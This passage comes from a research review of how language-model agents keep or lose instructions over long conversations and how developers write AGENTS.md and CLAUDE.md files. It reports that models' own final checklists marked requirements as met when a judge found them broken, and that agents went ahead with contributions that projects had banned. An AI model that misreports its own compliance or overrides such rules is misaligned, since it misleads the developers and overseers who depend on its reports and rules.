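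In 91% of the proposals that counted towards the knows-but-violates rate, Opus judged that the model had stretched one requirement or handled it ambiguously but had clearly broken none. Human raters were harsher, finding at least one outright violation in 15 of 41 pressure runs and 2 of 26 single answers. Of the requirements they marked as not fully met, they considered 59 violated and 47 stretched.

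One run with the measles brief shows how hard these failures can be to classify. Flash-Lite's first proposal excluded counties with fewer than 1,000 residents, although the brief set the limit at 10,000. Flash-Lite reproduced the limit correctly after the fifth turn, but used 1,000 again in its final proposal. Opus counted this as a stretch when it scored the whole proposal and as a violation when it checked each requirement separately. The mistake also first appeared before any pressure was applied, although the run counts towards the pressure condition.

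The models' own checks did not catch such errors. Flash-Lite's final checklist included the wrong limit and marked it as satisfied. Across five models, Kruthof found 282 cases where the judge considered a requirement stretched or broken. The models' final checklists marked the requirement as met in 223 of these cases and flagged it as a problem in none.

Other evidence suggests that models often keep access to information they don't act on. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), after 140 turns GPT-4o's summaries still included all 12 facts it had to track. That test measured only recall, and some of the facts came up repeatedly in the conversation. After each of 79 failures, Zhu and Yuan asked the model to state the rule, and it could in 70 cases. In one of their examples, GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones eight turns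 after being told never to recommend anything above $50.

Models may have been able to state the rule in fewer than 70 of the 79 failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 59 of those failures and could supposedly state the rule in 53 of them. But in a smaller test by Zhu and Yuan, Gemini stated the rule in none of ten conversations and Claude in one. Claude sometimes refused to state a rule it was following, so a failed recall test doesn't always mean a model has lost the rule.

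### Eight formatting rules in a debugging session

Prohibitions held up well in DriftBench but poorly in a study of longer agent runs. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had 12 models investigate a simulated computer failure. At the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including the incident number INC-08453 in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After a few specific requests, the user just asked the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the run, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, which a program checked against the rules.

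Gamage reports results for each rule from four models. The table shows the percentage of summaries that followed each of three rules when the model had only the tools it needed. Each figure comes from about 30 runs.

| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | No bullet points, turn 25 | Incident number, turn 5 | Incident number, turn 25 | Required ending, turn 5 | Required ending, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
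| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 33 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 63 | 37 | 100 | 43 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron broke prohibitions significantly more often than requirements, and Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. That conclusion fits Mistral well but the other two less well, since Qwen usually left out the required ending and Nemotron improved at following the requirements as the runs got longer.

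The decay was also mostly confined to one prohibition, the ban on bullet points. All four models still avoided "however" in at least 97% of their summaries at turn 25. The only other large decline was in Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks, which fell from 100% to 53%. Bullet points suit a detailed incident summary, and a long answer gives a model many opportunities to use them. Gamage classes the ban on bullet points and the requirement to include the incident number as equally hard, but copying a number once seems much easier than avoiding a habitual format throughout. In Mittal's experiments, too, models given extra work followed bans on certain words better than rules about how an answer should end. Whether a rule requires or prohibits something may therefore matter less than how strongly the task pushes the model toward breaking it.

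A model's earlier answers could reinforce either kind of behaviour. Once the incident number has appeared in ten responses, the model has ten examples to copy, and any bullet points it has used also serve as examples. Gamage acknowledges that this could explain some of the difference. Testing it would require replacing the earlier answers with ones that follow every rule and then asking for the summary.

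#### Unused tool descriptions

In another version of the experiment, the agents also received about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools that they did not need for the investigation. These descriptions resemble the mattress rules, which the refund agent did not need either, although they cover tools rather than rules.

In most runs, Gamage added these descriptions partway through, eight turns before the summary, so they were not part of the setup. They were present from the beginning only in the runs that ended at turn 5. In those runs, eight of the 12 models broke at least one rule more often with the descriptions than without them, one did so less often, and three showed no difference. The share of runs with a broken rule rose from 27% to 63% for Mistral and from 3% to 23% for Llama 3.3 70B. The average increase across all 12 models was about 13 percentage points. This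 is some of the more direct evidence that unused material at the start can make agents break rules, although it doesn't show that unused rules would have the same effect.

Length alone does not seem to explain the effect. Gamage gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama descriptions of 20 monitoring tools that were slightly longer than the cloud-computing ones. The monitoring descriptions had 38% of the cloud-computing descriptions' effect on Gemini and no effect on Llama. Neither model is among the four with results for each rule, so it isn't clear whether length also fails to explain the decay in those four.

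Gamage also found that the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, but the number of turns did not after controlling for tokens. Tracking context size may therefore be more useful to developers than counting messages. But the tool descriptions added both tokens and distracting content, so this analysis can't separate their effects.

Gamage proposes that the policy file loses influence because the model's attention is spread over more and more text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes a similar hypothesis to Li and others, who in 2024 found drift within eight rounds of conversation. Gamage did not test the proposed explanation, because the companies that run these models don't give outsiders access to the attention weights. The explanation doesn't by itself show why the model kept following the ban on "however" but not the ban on bullet points in the same file.

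### Reminders and checkpoints

If models lose track of rules as a conversation grows, repeating the rules should help. In MMMT-IF, repeating every rule at the end of the prompt raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. The rules in that test appeared at different points in the conversation, so part of the benefit may have come from collecting them in one place. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, but does not report testing this.

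Zhu and Yuan repeated the rule after a model had broken it. This fully restored compliance in 53% of failed cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67% to 100% for the other models that broke the rule. Some of these models might have recovered if the user had asked again without repeating the rule.

The checkpoints in DriftBench had less consistent effects. They lowered Qwen's knows-but-violates rate by 19 points but made little difference for Llama or Flash-Lite, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 25.0% with or without them. Sonnet's rate fell by 12 points. A limit on output length had cut off many of Sonnet's final proposals, and among the complete ones, the rate fell from 100% to 55%, though that comparison includes only 26 runs without checkpoints and 20 with them.

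Kruthof also tried a more specific reminder. A second model checked the proposal after each of the first five turns. If it found a clear violation, it named the broken requirement in a warning before the next turn. Flash-Lite's rate fell from 76.3% to 50.0%. The rates for Sonnet, Llama and Qwen did not change detectably, but with only about 38 monitored runs per model, the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

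Reminders may work better when a model has trouble finding a rule than when a user's request competes with it. In DriftBench, the models could already reproduce the requirements, and the user kept asking for more after each checkpoint.

A reminder can also do harm if it repeats a rule that has changed. Zhu and Yuan had users cancel or revise a rule partway through a conversation, for example by asking for answers to end with DONE instead of END. Without a reminder, models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 answers. When the software kept inserting the old rule, they followed it in 26 of 35. When it inserted the revised rule instead, they never followed the old one.

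## How instructions to deployed agents are written and what tests of the advice show

Outdated rules are common in practice because developers keep adding to instruction files and seldom remove anything. Most of the experiments so far used rules that researchers wrote for the experiment. Several studies from 2026 instead examined the files that developers write for working agents, and a few tested whether the usual advice about those files works.

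### What developers put in the files

In his census of popular code repositories, Zarzycki split the instruction files into 341,852 statements, an average of 57 per project. About half of a typical project's statements are rules, and the rest describe the project or point to commands and documents. Conditional rules are common. More than half of the projects tie at least one rule to a particular moment in the work, and a similar share state at least one exception.

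Language models did this sorting. They agreed with Zarzycki's own reading 82 to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43 to 50% of the time on its subject. The figures on how many statements are rules are therefore more reliable than those on what the rules are about.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, extracted 7,310 rules from 83 projects built with AI code editors such as Cursor, or about 88 per project. The 99 practitioners they surveyed considered rules about architecture (how the parts of a program fit together) highly important, but the files mostly held rules about workflow and formatting. About 78% of respondents said they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a prohibition without changing the existing rules. If their accounts are accurate, failures lead to longer specifications.

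*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* counts common mistakes in 100 files from popular projects. Sixty-two files repeated rules that a formatting program or similar tool already enforces, 42 exceeded Anthropic's recommended limit of 200 lines, and 35 contained specialised instructions that belonged in a separate skill. Files with specialised or conflicting instructions were 83% more likely to exceed the limit. However, the list of mistakes comes from 14 articles of advice, so the counts measure how often developers depart from that advice, but not whether doing so causes harm.

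Studies like these describe files and usually don't measure compliance. Cai and colleagues partly measured it by checking code before and after 160 rule changes. The share that complied rose from 49% to 72%. But they judged the earlier code against the updated rule, which didn't exist when that code was written, and developers may have fixed the code themselves when they changed the rule.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. When developers wrote the rules, the existing code already violated 33 of them, and nearly all of those violations remained. An agent in such a project sees code that contradicts its instruction file. Among 7,480 later code changes, those with signs of an agent's help introduced a violation 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for the others. With only 14 new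 violations in total, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why the files keep growing

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended up with 39. Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of the file at once. In 52 files tracked through such a rewrite, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% per edit before the rewrite and 4.8% per edit after it.

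Outside these rewrites, developers become less likely to delete an instruction as it gets older. Chakrabarti thinks this is because people forget why it was there. Developers might instead be deleting bad instructions early and keeping the useful ones, but a statistical model of that process fitted the histories worse than a constant deletion rate did.

It is also hard to test whether a rule is still needed. Suppose a file contains both "run the tests before committing" and "never commit untested code". Deleting either changes nothing because the other covers the same case, so a developer who tested them one at a time might conclude that both are useless. Being certain would require testing every combination of rules, which is about 550 billion combinations for a file with 39 instructions. A note saying why someone added a rule can save most of that work, but Chakrabarti found such notes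 for only 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki counted any stated reason and found none for 74.0% of directives.

Chakrabarti tested these notes by having language models maintain prompts over 51 rounds. The models had to work out from censored feedback which hidden requirements the prompts should cover. Prompts maintained without notes ended up with about three times as many instructions as they needed, while those maintained with notes were almost exactly the right size. Compliance with the requirements was 44.0% in both cases, so the extra instructions did no visible harm. This is weak evidence about long files, because the reference prompts averaged about two instructions and the bloated ones only around seven.

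He then tried larger files from 11 real projects. Two judge models scored 680 pairings of a task and an instruction under four versions of each file.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111.4 | 42.1 |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5 |
| Pruned by a model without notes | 104.7 | 37.6 |
| Pruned by a model with notes | 92.4 | 44.2 |

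The projects' own rewrites removed three quarters of the instructions, and compliance fell by about 4.5 points. An agent is unlikely to follow a deleted instruction, and this loss could hide an improvement on the instructions that remain, so the result doesn't show that long files are harmless. Pruning with notes gave the best result, but only 2.1 points better than the original file. The 17.7% improvement in the paper's abstract matches a comparison with the other shortened versions.

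Claude Code already supports comments in prompts, though Chakrabarti asks why prompts don't have them yet. According to Anthropic, it removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before adding the file to the prompt, but a model that opens the file directly can still read them. A developer can therefore record the reason for every rule without lengthening the prompt.

### Agents with and without an instruction file

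Agents may follow an instruction file closely and still do no better at their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. It also used 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no such files, so the agents generated their own.

Developer-written files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%. Generated files lowered it by 2% on the same tasks and by 0.5% on the well-known projects. None of these differences was significant, but the generated files significantly raised costs, by 20 to 23%.

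Widespread disobedience is an unlikely explanation, since agents used the package manager *uv* 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The files therefore influenced behaviour, though this result doesn't show what share of the rules the agents followed. With a file, agents also ran more tests and read more of the project, and GPT-5.2 used about 20% more reasoning tokens when the file was written by developers. Some instructions therefore seem to have added to the agents' load as they worked, as a rule to run more tests would.

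*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success. Claude Code and Codex worked on up to 17 tasks from three projects, with either no context file, the whole file in the prompt, or topic pages that they could open when needed. Success rates ranged from 53% to 56% for Claude Code and from 53% to 59% for Codex. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

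Khatri's review of the near misses suggests why a file might not help. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. This was an engineering mistake, and no fact about the project would obviously have prevented it. An instruction file can still be worthwhile in ways that test results don't measure, such as setting rules for how to name things or which libraries to avoid.

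### Advice on length, contradictions and order

Anthropic and OpenAI both call for short instruction files. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines. OpenAI's Codex has a command that writes a first AGENTS.md file, and *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* reports that OpenAI prompts the agent to write a concise document covering the project's structure, commands, conventions and tests.

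There is little direct evidence for Anthropic's claim that longer files reduce adherence. McMillan found no detectable effect on adherence between 25 and 500 lines, and Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of file length on task success. Compliance does fall in tests with long lists of rules, but nearly every rule in those lists applied to the answer. Cost is a better-supported reason to keep a file short, because the software sends the whole file with every request. Anthropic points out that splitting the file into imported parts doesn't reduce this cost, since the parts load at the same time.

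The advice to remove contradictions has firmer support, including Dhuri's experiment, in which an accidental conflict between two rules lowered Codex's test score by almost a third. Claude Code's audit command might have missed that conflict because it arose only when a task left out a certain detail. A rule can also conflict with the existing code, as in Ghimire and Damian's 33 cases, even if the instructions contain no contradictions.

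Claude Code loads an organisation's rules first, then the user's personal rules, then the project's. Within a project, files closer to the folder where the agent starts load later. Loading later does not guarantee that a rule wins, since Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either rule when a personal rule and a project rule conflict. McMillan compared five positions within a file and found no clear effect. A developer who wants one rule to override another should therefore write the exception into the rule, though this makes the specification more conditional.

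Anthropic also recommends concrete wording, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". Zarzycki notes that *Agent Skill Evolution* attributes most of the gains from skills to rules that name specific commands or paths. Only 3.5% of the directives in his census are vague. Concrete wording can increase the number of rules, since one vague line about formatting may become five specific ones, but the longer version could still be easier to follow.

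### Loading a rule only when it applies

The refund agent could avoid reading about mattresses if its software looked up the order first and added the mattress rules only when the order contained a mattress. For the customer with the kettle, the fifteen-rule agent would then be given only the same five rules as the simpler agent. The company would still have to maintain all fifteen, but the software would check the conditions.

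Claude Code's file-specific rules already work this way, using a list of files that the developer puts at the top of each rule. With skills, the model usually has to identify when one is relevant, and agents with a large library of skills often failed to do so.

Evidence that selective loading improves compliance is modest. Zhou and colleagues found a small gain. One of Khatri's projects allows a direct comparison, because its topic page contained the same text as its instruction file. The text warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt with no file, 2.4 times with the text in the prompt, and 1.7 times when it had to open the page. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, and only four tasks allowed the comparison.

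If the trigger fails, the agent never sees the rule. Suppose an agent follows a rule 90% of the time when all the rules are in its prompt and 93% of the time when only the relevant ones are. If it always breaks a rule it hasn't seen, selective loading makes it follow the rule less often overall once the trigger misses more than about 3% of the cases where the rule applies. For a rule about payments or deleting data, the longer prompt may be safer.

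Triggers can fail in several ways:

- A mistake in the list of files can disable a rule silently. In Claude Code, a pattern with a stray square bracket matches nothing. (If the whole heading is unreadable, the software loads the rule for every file, which is the safer failure.)
- The agent may reach the file by an unexpected route. Viewing a single file with a simple command triggers the rule, but a script that rewrites hundreds of files may not.
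- Some rules have no natural file path. "Ask before deleting customer data" could apply almost anywhere.

A late trigger can also make a rule harder to follow, because the agent may already have planned its work when the rule arrives. In SEQUOR, models did worse when they received rules one at a time than when they had all the rules from the start.

The risk is greater when the agent has to find the rule itself. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 tasks from 49 open-source projects. The projects had rules for AI contributors, such as disclosing the AI's involvement or running certain checks. When the software did not automatically load the file containing the rules, agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs. Of the 248 violations, 242 occurred in runs where the agent had not opened the file.

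Putting the exact rule in AGENTS.md helped with some rules and not others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 truthfully disclosed its involvement in 77% of runs, up from 37%, while GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in only 8%, up from 4%. Under a ban on AI contributions, three of the four agents never declined, and the fourth, GPT-5.5, declined in 3 of 30 runs. The ban conflicts with the task, so a better trigger would do little to make agents follow it.

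### Turning written rules into automatic checks

A developer can also have software check whether the agent follows the rules as it works. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that splits an instruction file into separate rules, uses the headings to work out what each one covers, and has a model write a check for each rule. For example, if the file forbids the command "npm run compile", the tool puts a small program in front of *npm*. When the agent tries the forbidden command, the program blocks it and displays the rule. Other checks search the code for banned patterns or forbidden links between its parts. If a rule requires judgement, a judge model reviews the code and can issue a warning but cannot block the change.

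Sharma tested the tool with GPT-5.2 on 300 tasks from 12 projects averaging 66 checks each. Another version of the agent received comments from a critic model instead. With either kind of feedback, the agent could make up to five rounds of corrections. The table gives the share of final code changes with no violations, which is a form of whole-specification compliance.

| Method | Changes with no violations (%) | Average violations per change | Tasks solved (%) | Average time (seconds) |
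|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 67.0 | 0.62 | 53.0 | 328 |
| Comments from a critic model | 50.3 | 1.01 | 52.3 | 461 |
| Automatic checks | 88.3 | 0.14 | 57.3 | 422 |

The 21-point gain over the prompt alone is large, but the comparison favours the tool. The tool's own checks were used to judge whether changes were compliant, and only the agent using the tool could correct its work against those checks. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and found that only 83% were real, so some of the gain may come from agents changing acceptable code to satisfy a faulty check. The higher share of solved tasks is more reassuring because it was measured with the projects' own tests (p = .031 against the prompt alone).

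Sharma concludes that the critic model made compliance worse, but the numbers behind this look doubtful. For changes made with the critic's comments, the paper reports 151 (50.3%) without violations and an average of 1.01 violations under both the automatic checks and the critic's own judgement. The other two methods scored very differently on the two measures. If the 50.3% is really the critic's judgement, it should be compared with the 29.2% of prompt-only changes that the critic judged free of violations, and the critic's comments would appear to have helped.

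A language model also wrote the instruction files for this test, using each project's documentation and settings. Rules from these sources may be easier to turn into checks than those developers write for agents. Sharma's tool interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant it for only one folder.

Yang and colleagues' results support giving agents feedback after a violation. When an agent had skipped the required checks, a single message naming the rule led it to run them in 58 of 62 runs. But the same kind of message got agents to withdraw a banned contribution in only 13 of 117. The reminders in long conversations also had little effect when the user kept asking for something that conflicted with a rule.

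### Broad principles and detailed rules

Developers could also replace many detailed rules with a few principles and rely on the model's judgement. OpenAI has moved in this direction with its Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). An earlier version was much more detailed. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it was meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request and included default guidance on formatting.

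In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept some firm boundaries but removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

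The Model Spec guides training as well as prompts, so the change is poor evidence about how to write a system prompt. Training can use many examples to teach a model what "care" means, but a developer who writes "treat customers with care" relies on what the model has already learned. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. Even if this works, a developer will still need to tell a refund agent that the company allows thirty days for returns, because the agent can't derive that number from principles.

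Principles also move some of the difficulty from writing the instructions to applying them. If a company replaces its ten product rules with "make fair decisions about returns", the specification is shorter, but the agent has to decide what is fair for each return. Two customers with the same problem might get different answers. It is also harder to tell whether the agent broke a rule, so fewer recorded violations could mean only that the specification has less in it to check.

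The main argument for detailed rules is that it is easier to check whether they were followed. Ghimire and Damian could identify 33 violated rules because each one named specific parts of a program. They could not have tested "keep the architecture clean" in the same way. Sharma adds that an automatic check shows how the tool has interpreted a rule, so a developer can read and correct the check before an agent starts work.

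Software can enforce some detailed rules, so they don't all have to stay in the prompt. The refund agent's software could allow payments only to the original payment method and add the case number to the end of every reply. The prompt would then need only three of the original five rules, and the company could still check all five. Soldani (2026) notes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that companies can also export a record of each permission decision for an auditor.
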